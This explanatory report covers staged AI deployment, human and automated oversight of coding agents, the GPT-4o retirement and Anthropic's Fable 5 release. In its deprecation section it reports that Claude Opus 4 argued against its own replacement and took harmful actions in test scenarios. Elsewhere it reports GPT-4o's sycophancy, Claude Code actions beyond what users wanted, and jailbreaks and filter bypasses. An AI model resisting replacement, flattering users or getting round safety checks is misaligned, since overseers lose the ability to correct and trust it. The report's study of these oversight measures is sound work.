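Reviewers mark an output "bad" if it could lead to the wrong official response, such as a note saying that a client uses drugs when the client denied it. They mark it "partial" if it has a significant error that would cause only inconvenience, such as giving a task to the wrong person. The rates of bad and partial outputs must both fall below a limit before the next phase starts, and the limits get stricter each time. If errors rise and stay high, the tool goes back a phase.

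The weekly limits also determine how quickly Recidiviz can learn how often the tool produces bad outputs. By the rule of three, reviewers must read about 300 outputs without finding a bad one to rule out a rate above 1%. That takes 15 weeks at the first limit and six at the second. In the third phase, the tool handles four times as many meetings, but staff read only about 20 outputs a week at the limits, down from 50. Recidiviz then relies heavily on an AI model that it has trained to grade outputs the way its reviewers do. It still checks some of the outputs that this model passes, because that is the only way to find the bad ones the model misses.

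The scheme has two big advantages over a product that asks its users to supervise. Recidiviz's reviewers are paid to find faults, whereas an officer mainly wants to finish the paperwork. Somebody outside the conversation can also send the tool back a phase, even if officers like it. But Inagaki doesn't give the limits or the error rates, so outsiders can't tell how strict the gates are. The scheme also gives no role as testers or reviewers to the people whose words the tool records, who have the most to lose.

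### Seven stages for upgrading an agent

Recidiviz continues its reviews after release partly because the underlying AI models can change. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose a process for replacing part of an agent that is already at work. They tested it on a simulated robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each new version of a module goes through seven stages:

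1. In registration, the system records the version's origin, permissions and estimated risk, but the agent can't use it yet.
2. Compatibility checks establish whether the rest of the system can still operate the module, whether existing rules cover everything it may do, whether it behaves as expected, and whether the system can recover if it fails.
3. In a sandbox, an isolated test environment, the module attempts normal tasks and then tasks with noise, delays or missing tools.
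4. In shadow deployment, it receives the same live inputs as the current version but doesn't control the arm.
5. At activation, it goes into use if the evidence is good enough, with stricter conditions where people are nearby.
6. Monitoring looks for changes in performance, rule violations and unusual behaviour.
7. If necessary, a rollback restores the previous version, and the system keeps a record of the whole process.

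The recovery check is the most unusual part. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping module that presses 40% harder and skips an alignment check. It succeeds more often and keeps each movement within the force limit, so it would pass a canary release that counts only failures and delays. But the rollback procedure depended on the alignment check, so the system would no longer be able to roll back. The furniture shop has the same problem if a new assistant no longer records which refunds it has made.

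The experiment compared three ways of handling upgrades over six rounds, with 15 runs of each.

| Approach | Tasks completed in the last round | Unsafe activations in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install every new version immediately | 72.9% | 60% |
| Use the seven stages | 67.4% | 0% |

Installing every upgrade improved performance by 7.4 percentage points, while the staged process tested by Qin and colleagues improved it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These figures don't support their conclusion that the process keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Results varied a lot between runs, so the gap may be partly chance. A company would often accept a smaller improvement to avoid unsafe versions, but it should know that it is giving up some performance.

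The results from each stage show why the process needs several. Early screening blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 good ones. One faulty version got through because it raised the anomaly rate by 4 percentage points, below the limit of 5. Shadow deployment found 40% of the faults caught before activation, including every case in which a module kept retrying, all of which the sandbox had missed. When conditions changed after activation, rollback restored safe operation only about 80% of the time.

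That last figure is worrying because rollback is easier in a simulator, which can instantly put everything back in place, than on a real arm, which might be holding something. The researchers also planted the faults themselves and designed them to violate the four things the process checks. In a further experiment with different safety rules, the process stopped every faulty version but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones (the paper labels this figure inconsistently). The study usefully demonstrates how the stages fit together, but it is weak evidence of how well they would work on a real agent.

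### Whether people notice a dangerous request

The best evidence on how well users supervise an agent comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and they probably also read it more carefully than one in a long series of requests to run commands.

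To find out whether people were checking requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

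Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because business customers who use automatic approval produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own work was at stake. Even so, supervision could be several times better in real use and still miss most dangerous commands. The decline during a session suggests that frequent requests are part of the problem.

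This casts doubt on OpenAI's estimate that confirmations prevent 90% of the harm from Operator's mistakes. If users caught only 13.6% of the mistakes the agent showed them, confirmations would prevent about 13% of the harm (0.92 × 0.136). The true figure is probably much higher, because most people can recognise a wrong name on an email more easily than a dangerous command, and Operator interrupts them only for consequential actions. OpenAI could measure it with a similar experiment.

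Experience changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

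Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, and may be a better use of their attention. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Neither reason is evidence that people catch dangerous actions, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

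Human supervision also decreases as tasks get harder. Among outside developers' agents, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million. These figures come from Claude's own classifications, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer has someone check the results later.

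### What would justify less supervision

Anthropic reduced supervision of Claude Code in stages. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an automatic check that blocks some actions instead of asking the user about them, as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. In August 2026 the check became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

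The experiment with paid testers provides a good reason for this change, because keeping a tired human in the process would have added almost nothing. People blocked only six dangerous commands that the automatic check had allowed. Together, the two would have stopped 943 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automatic check alone.

Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the automatic check missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against the newest models. The rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.4% if the attacks were independent. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if repeats of a scenario tend to turn out the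 same way, the bound is closer to 4%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A company should therefore measure how many faults its supervisors catch before it decides to remove them. The furniture shop could plant faulty drafts among the real ones and count how many its staff correct. If they catch a share h of the planted faults and correct a share c of the real drafts, the assistant's actual fault rate is roughly c / h. For example, if staff correct 3% of the real drafts and catch 30% of the planted faults, the actual fault rate is about 10%, and about 7% of drafts reach customers with a fault. Without the planted drafts, the shop would see only the 3% and might conclude that the assistant was nearly ready to work alone.

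Any replacement for human approval has to catch at least as many faults as human approval did, on cases its builders haven't seen. Anthropic tested a check on unseen cases with Apollo Research, an AI safety start-up. Apollo shared attacks that had worked, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks it had kept secret. The check now caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A test like this is much stronger evidence that a check works than a long period without complaints.

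Actions that nobody can undo need a higher standard than doing better than an inattentive person. The shop could let its assistant change delivery dates after good results in tests with planted faults, but keep human approval for refunds over £200. Staff would then see only a few requests a day and would probably read them. The shop should also decide beforehand, as Recidiviz does, how much errors would have to rise for it to restore the approvals it had removed.

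### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

Some failures are too rare to show up in any supervised pilot. To forecast them, Jones and colleagues take the ten test requests most likely to produce a harmful answer and use the probabilities of those answers to estimate how the risk grows with scale.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often shrinks by about the same factor each time n becomes ten times larger. In an invented test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest request in a hundred might have a one in 100 million chance of a harmful answer (10⁻⁸), and the riskiest in a thousand a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶). The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Two more such steps give

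6 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 3.4,

so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should have a probability of about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400. An attacker who found that request could simply repeat it until it worked.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the riskiest request in the test had a probability of 10⁻⁶·⁴ instead of 10⁻⁶, the factor would be 0.8 and the forecast would be about one in 12,500, one-fifth of the original.

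In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of how risky the riskiest request would be came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all test sizes, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release too early. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average request.

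Jones and colleagues also tried forecasting behavior more relevant to agents. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the smaller test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast matters most. A model that picks the safe answer in a multiple-choice test may also act differently when it has access to an email account and a password.

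Several assumptions can fail. Later requests may not resemble the test requests, because attackers adapt to a product and ordinary users find new uses for it. A small test may contain no example of the riskiest kind of request, in which case the ten highest probabilities measure a different risk. The experiments extrapolated to deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while popular products handle billions of requests. Testing agents is also difficult in practice, because estimating a small probability can mean repeating the same task hundreds of times in an environment where the agent's actions do no harm.

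Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using the highest probability seen so far as a warning sign. This would suit a phased release like Recidiviz's, because each phase would supply a larger and more realistic sample for forecasting the next. If the previous forecast turned out much too low, the company would have a reason to stop before admitting more users.

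## OpenAI retires GPT-4o while people still want it (2025–2026)

After the rollback of April 2025, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for three more months. On August 7, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, the old models disappeared from it, and old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent.

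OpenAI sensibly wanted GPT-5 to choose a suitable model for each request, because the company's menu of models confused people and many never left the default. But users began protesting within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, according to TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*. By August 12 every paying user had GPT-4o back, but free users did not.

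Willison also recorded that Altman promised, without giving numbers, that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support GPT-4o and would give "plenty of notice" before removing it.

In September OpenAI began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had chosen, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In late October Altman said that paying adults would keep access to GPT-4o, at least for now. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could use it until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

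Outside developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. But Wu points out that on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest remaining fixed version dates from November 2024, so developers couldn't offer exactly the model that users had lost.

### How many people 0.1% was

OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many people that was. In the TechCrunch article *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, Silberling (2026) applied the percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. Fortune (2026) applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got 100,000.

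TechCrunch calculated its figure as if OpenAI had divided the number of people who chose GPT-4o on a given day by the number who used ChatGPT in a week. If OpenAI divided by that day's users instead, the result is 400,000, assuming for illustration that half of weekly users open ChatGPT on a typical day. But a daily count misses people who used the model only on other days. If each user chose it on three days a week, 400,000 daily users would mean about 930,000 people (400,000 × 7/3).

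The percentage OpenAI cited as a reason to remove GPT-4o also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it. OpenAI had already made the model hard to reach. According to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, users had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat. If one ChatGPT user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

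### The reasons OpenAI gave and the one it left out

OpenAI gave two other reasons. It had built what people liked about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Retiring old models would also let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

The announcement did not mention safety. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials said in internal meetings that OpenAI was also retiring GPT-4o because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. These sources are anonymous, but their account fits Altman's public statement in October that some users loved the model and that it was harming others.

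OpenAI was also facing lawsuits. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 cases involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed someone else. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, notes that several of the lawsuits accuse OpenAI of causing wrongful death. Consolidating the cases did not settle whether these allegations are true. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the lawsuits forced the retirement, but they have an interest in saying so, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

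OpenAI was defending 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, so it was probably unwilling to say publicly that the model was dangerous. Still, leaving safety out of its explanation made the retirement harder to defend. Users could dispute the claim that hardly anyone wanted the model by signing a petition, and over 20,000 people did. If OpenAI had published evidence that GPT-4o harmed some of its users more than the newer models did, the protesters would have had to address that evidence.

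### What the protesters wanted

Three studies examine the protest, which spread under the hashtag #keep4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) looks at the first reactions in Japanese and English. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers nine days in August 2025, and Wu's study covers eight months. The table shows how many posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o.

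| Study | Sample | Who classified the posts | Posts expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 posts, August 8–9, 2025 | The author and GPT-5 | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English ones |
| Lai | 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts | Two researchers | 27% |
| Wu | 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts | GPT-4o mini | 15% of the posts clear enough to classify |

The results differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. Wu counted attachment only when somebody gave it as a reason to keep the model, while Naito counted any post that described the model as something like a friend or partner. Wu has also finished only part of the reliability checks, on a sample of 200 posts.

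Attachment was only part of the complaint. In Lai's sample, 13% of posts described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about half of those also expressed attachment. Others objected to having no choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. Lai suggests that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. That is plausible, but 31 posts is a very small sample, and people who write "forced" are probably already thinking about rights.

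In Wu's larger sample, 27,560 posts contained a specific demand. The most common was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%), followed by keeping or restoring access (42%), a fairer transition (about 12%), and compensation or similar redress (1%). Many protesters wanted things that a company could give them without keeping the model, which counts against the view in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the protest was a grief reaction rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities.

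None of the three studies shows how most GPT-4o users felt. People who quietly switched to GPT-5.2 had no reason to post, and even if every account in Wu's sample belonged to a daily user, the sample would cover at most 6% of daily users by the lowest estimate.

### What Replika's users lost in 2023

The evidence on distress is better for Replika, an app that offers an AI companion as a friend, partner or spouse. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that had previously engaged in it now replied, "let's change the subject".

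De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The mood had not shifted this way at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal very likely caused the shift. The researchers counted posts, so the number of users who became ill remains unknown.

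They also asked 120 Replika users to rate, on a scale up to 100, how much they would mourn losing various things. Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but above a favourite brand (47). The researchers recruited through Replika's forums, so these users were probably more devoted than most.

In an experiment, 320 users of AI companions imagined that the company had updated their companion. The average mourning score was 8 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it became cold towards them, and 39 if it became cold but they could return to the old version. In another experiment, the updates made the companion more capable. Better language skills alone raised the score from 14 to 21, and it reached 40 when the improved companion was also in love with 600 other users. The participants only imagined these losses, but the results help explain why people who missed GPT-4o took little comfort in a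 more intelligent GPT-5.

Seven weeks after removing erotic role-play, Replika restored it for people who had joined before February 1, and the experiment suggests that this helped. But in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found a risk in leaving people unsure whether a loss is final. They read about 800 posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions. Users who thought their companion could come back often kept trying to repair it. One described repeatedly feeding old conversations into new models and called it an addiction. Users who had ended the relationship themselves found closure more easily, though they were presumably readier to leave.

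OpenAI restored GPT-4o without saying how long it would stay available, and users had almost six months to grow more attached to a model the company had already tried to remove. Lasting access to an old model may comfort people, but temporary access like this may only keep them hoping.

### Arguments for ending GPT-4o, and the replies

Harm is the strongest reason for the retirement. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, told the Journal that most of its 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions involved GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o was the default model for 451 days and would dominate such a list even if it were no worse than other models. OpenAI's sycophancy tests are more informative, and GPT-4o did far worse on them than GPT-5. Silberling reports that it was still the company's worst model on this measure when OpenAI retired it.

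GPT-4o's defenders reply that it also saved lives. A 42-year-old marketer told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. He may well be right, and the claims in the lawsuits may be true too, because the same warmth that reassures one person can feed another's delusion. But this is a reason to keep GPT-4o only if newer models can't help such people equally well, and nobody has published a comparison.

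Cost is a weaker argument for retiring the model. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in line with the number of models. A commenter on *Anthropic Commits to Model Weight Preservation* doubted this because OpenAI offers around 100 models through its API. OpenAI also kept a version of GPT-4o running in the API, so removing the model from ChatGPT saved less than shutting it down would have. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes a user who proposed charging $10,000 a month for it. A high price would cover the cost, but the most dependent users would pay the most, and the model would be no safer.

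OpenAI's claim to have built better replacements is hard to judge because what counts as better depends on what people used GPT-4o for. Among posts in Wu's sample that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. OpenAI had said that the feedback improved GPT-5.1, among others, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had settled on it had to switch again.

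Supporting an old model takes attention away from current ones, particularly if the old model needs special safeguards. But this applies to every old product, so a company can't use it to decide which one to retire or when.

### Arguments for keeping it, and the replies

The most serious objection to the retirement is that some people depended on GPT-4o. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that suddenly losing a companion can cause grief and depression, and could contribute to suicide if the companion had a therapeutic role. The reply is that dependence usually deepens with time, so waiting makes the ending worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers attachment strong enough to make people fight a model's withdrawal a safety concern in itself. That concern is reasonable, but a company could use it to dismiss any complaint as a symptom of dependence. Users'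 dependence is a good reason to retire a feature slowly and with support, but not to keep it forever.

The retirement also disrupted people's work. One person in Lai's sample had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. This complaint was strong in August 2025 but weaker in February 2026, when people had notice and programmers could switch to the API. But businesses got 64 days to replace GPT-4o in their custom GPTs, while a self-employed writer on a $20 plan got 15 days.

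Users also complained that they had no say. OpenAI could have consulted them and still made the final decision itself. In October, for instance, it could have published its evidence about harm, named a likely retirement date and asked people what they would need in order to switch. It had reason not to give users a veto, because no company can promise to run a product forever, and the people still using a product would almost never vote to end it.

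### Three other endings

Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old who had talked intensively with one of its chatbots died by suicide. Adults could still use the feature. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban much needed, but several users described it as "absolute hell". Closing a feature to one group suits cases where the danger is mainly to that group and the company can identify its members. OpenAI would have found this harder with GPT-4o, because the adults most at risk of delusions can't be identified by age and may not know they are at risk.

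OpenAI also closed Sora, its app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. People can miss an app like this even if they never confided in it. They most need to keep the videos they have made, so a reliable way to download them matters more than emotional support.

Anthropic has gone furthest in planning for retirement. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. Its reasons include the downsides for users of losing a model, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences. It also cites a safety concern, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against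 its own replacement and took harmful actions when it had no other way to prevent it.

When Anthropic tried the interview process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, the answers included a request for more support for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic published a guidance page for them in response. Stored weights don't help those users unless the company runs the model again. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to do so at some point.

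Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still choose it and that developers can request access. Anthropic also publishes a newsletter of essays written by the model, because it had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* criticises this. The newsletter may also make it harder for users attached to the model to accept that it has been retired.

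Opus 3 is also an easy case. Anthropic chose it partly because people loved it, and the company had considered Opus 3 its most aligned model at release, so keeping it available pleased users without any obvious danger. Anthropic hasn't promised to keep other models available, and its procedure doesn't settle what to do about a model that people love but that harms some of them.

### Why popularity can't settle it

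OpenAI cited low usage, and the protesters cited how much the remaining users loved the model. Both were probably right, because usage can fall while devotion among the remaining users rises, even if the model never changes.

Suppose a model has a million users. Of these, 900,000 are indifferent and approve of 60% of its answers, while 100,000 are fond of it and approve of 95%. Overall approval is

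0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 64%.

The company then introduces a new default model. Only 9,000 of the indifferent users keep choosing the old one, along with 50,000 of the fond ones. Usage has fallen by 94%, but approval is now

(9,000 × 60% + 50,000 × 95%) / 59,000 ≈ 90%.

OpenAI can say that almost everyone has stopped using GPT-4o, and its users can say that satisfaction has never been higher, but neither figure measures whether the model does people any good.

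Usage and approval are both poor tests of whether a feature serves a purpose. A feature with few users can matter a great deal to them, as Facebook's naming of friends in photos did for blind users. People also approve of flattery, which is how the April 2025 update passed its A/B test. To find out whether GPT-4o served a purpose, OpenAI would have had to say what the purpose was. For emotional support, the company could have checked whether people who used GPT-4o that way were less lonely after three months than similar people using another model. For creative work, writers could have judged drafts from both models without knowing which was which.

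### What an orderly retirement needs

GPT-4o's second removal clearly went better than its first. The table compares the two on six points that, judging from these cases, any retirement should cover.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to judge against | None stated | None stated |
| Trigger set in advance | None | None: Altman had promised to watch usage but gave no figure |
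| Notice | None | 15 days, or 64 for custom GPTs at businesses |
| Replacement | GPT-5, on the same day | GPT-5.2, already in use, with settings for warmth |
| Users' data | Old chats opened in GPT-5 | Old chats opened in newer models |
| Help for dependent users | None announced | A help page, after OpenAI consulted its council on well-being |

A team first states a feature's purpose, then chooses a trigger for retiring the feature if it fails that purpose. The furniture shop, which wants no more than 12% of customers to write again, could decide at the proposal stage to set a retirement date if the share stays above 13% for three months and repairs don't help. OpenAI could have decided in advance to retire any model that scored more than twice as badly for sycophancy as its best available model. GPT-4o scored nearly three times as badly as GPT-5, so it would have met that condition in August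 2025, and OpenAI would have had a better public reason for retiring it than low usage.

The right length of notice depends on who bears the harm. A long period helps users prepare, but if the feature is dangerous, it also prolongs the danger. A company can limit the danger while still giving existing users time to prepare by closing the feature to new users first, as Microsoft did with emotion recognition. Naito recommends keeping the old and new models both available for a short period. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o for almost six months, but users didn't know the period would end in February, so they had little reason to use the time to switch. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, large customers get a limited transition period with some older models, and individual subscribers could reasonably expect something similar.

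A company should test the replacement on what people actually used the old feature for. It could also withdraw the old feature in stages, moving a randomly chosen tenth of users first and checking for problems, much as a canary release limits the damage from a faulty update. If many of them become distressed or can't do their work, the company can improve the replacement or its support before moving everyone else.

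Users also need to be able to export their data, including conversations, saved memories and instructions. This helps people who want to rebuild a way of working on another service, but not those who regard the model itself as the companion. Lai quotes one user who wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." An archive may even make it harder for people who keep trying to repair a companion to stop.

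Those users need a clear ending and somewhere else to turn. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed screens for a companion that appears as a cloud, so that users expect it to be temporary from the start. As the end approaches, the companion reviews what they have practised in conversation and encourages them to use it with friends and family. The designs are illustrations, so it is unclear whether they would help, and they suit a new product better than one that people have used for two years without expecting it to end.

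A company retiring an existing product can at least say plainly that the decision is final, point people to human support and avoid mocking them. OpenAI handled the last of these badly in August 2025 when, according to Wu, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. By January 2026, staff were working out how to announce the retirement respectfully. They still scheduled it for the day before Valentine's Day, though some people regarded the model as their partner.

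## Limited releases, cancelled launches and quick withdrawals (2026)

People had used GPT-4o for almost two years when OpenAI retired it, and some had come to depend on it. A company can avoid much of that trouble by first releasing a model only to vetted users, or by cancelling it before anyone outside the company has used it. In 2026 Anthropic tried the first approach and OpenAI tried both. Anthropic and Meta also withdrew new products within days of launching them.

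### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that defend or maintain important software, so that they could fix weaknesses before criminals had a similar model. This limited release, called Project Glasswing, grew in early June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

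On June 9 Anthropic released the next version under two names. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some protections lifted. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, the same model with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

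The average is a poor guide to any one user's experience. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifiers diverted nearly all of them, the overall figure could stay below 5% while biologists hardly ever reached the new model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August it cut biology-related diversions by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. That is a good defence of broad filters, since a biologist who got Opus 4.8 was no worse off than before the launch.

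Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers. It needs these records to investigate attacks that become visible only across many requests. It promises to use them only for safety, log human access to them and delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases. If the furniture shop moved its assistant to Fable 5, Anthropic would hold the names and addresses of the shop's customers for a month, and the shop's lawyer would have to agree to that first.

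### What justified opening Fable 5 to everyone

Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The main evidence came from a public programme that offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to help with a whole class of forbidden requests. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 harmful requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none of the requests.

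Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

By the rule of three, 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. A hundred attackers who each spent ten hours a week on Fable 5 would put in 1,000 hours a week, so the test couldn't rule out three universal jailbreaks a week. Hours aren't equally productive, and the British institute's quick progress suggests that experts achieve much more per hour than amateurs. Anthropic wanted its filters to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale, and it didn't claim that the filters were unbreakable.

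The two months of limited release added little to this evidence. Glasswing partners could show what the model did for defenders, but they worked without Fable 5's new filters. Anthropic had also chosen them because it trusted them, so they had no reason to attack the filters and couldn't show how well the filters would stand up to criminals.

Critics were uneasy about the pace. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months before the public release, Anthropic had considered no existing protections sufficient. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* questioned whether the test results would hold up in practice. Nolan noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks thought the timing was partly competitive but favoured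 wider access, because a capability that only 200 organisations have does little for everyone else's defences.

Speed alone doesn't prove that Anthropic was careless, because it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the filters in the month before the launch. Its jump from about 200 vetted organisations to the whole public in a day is harder to defend. OpenAI had made a similar jump with DALL·E 2, from thousands of users to an invitation for a million. Anthropic could have first given Fable 5, with its filters, to a few thousand ordinary subscribers for two weeks. That would have shown how often harmless requests set off the filters and given outside researchers time to report weaknesses before everyone had access.

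### Fable 5 goes offline after three days

On June 12 the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

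The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, every one it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, although it reports that the US government's AI testing centre also considered the filters extraordinarily strong.

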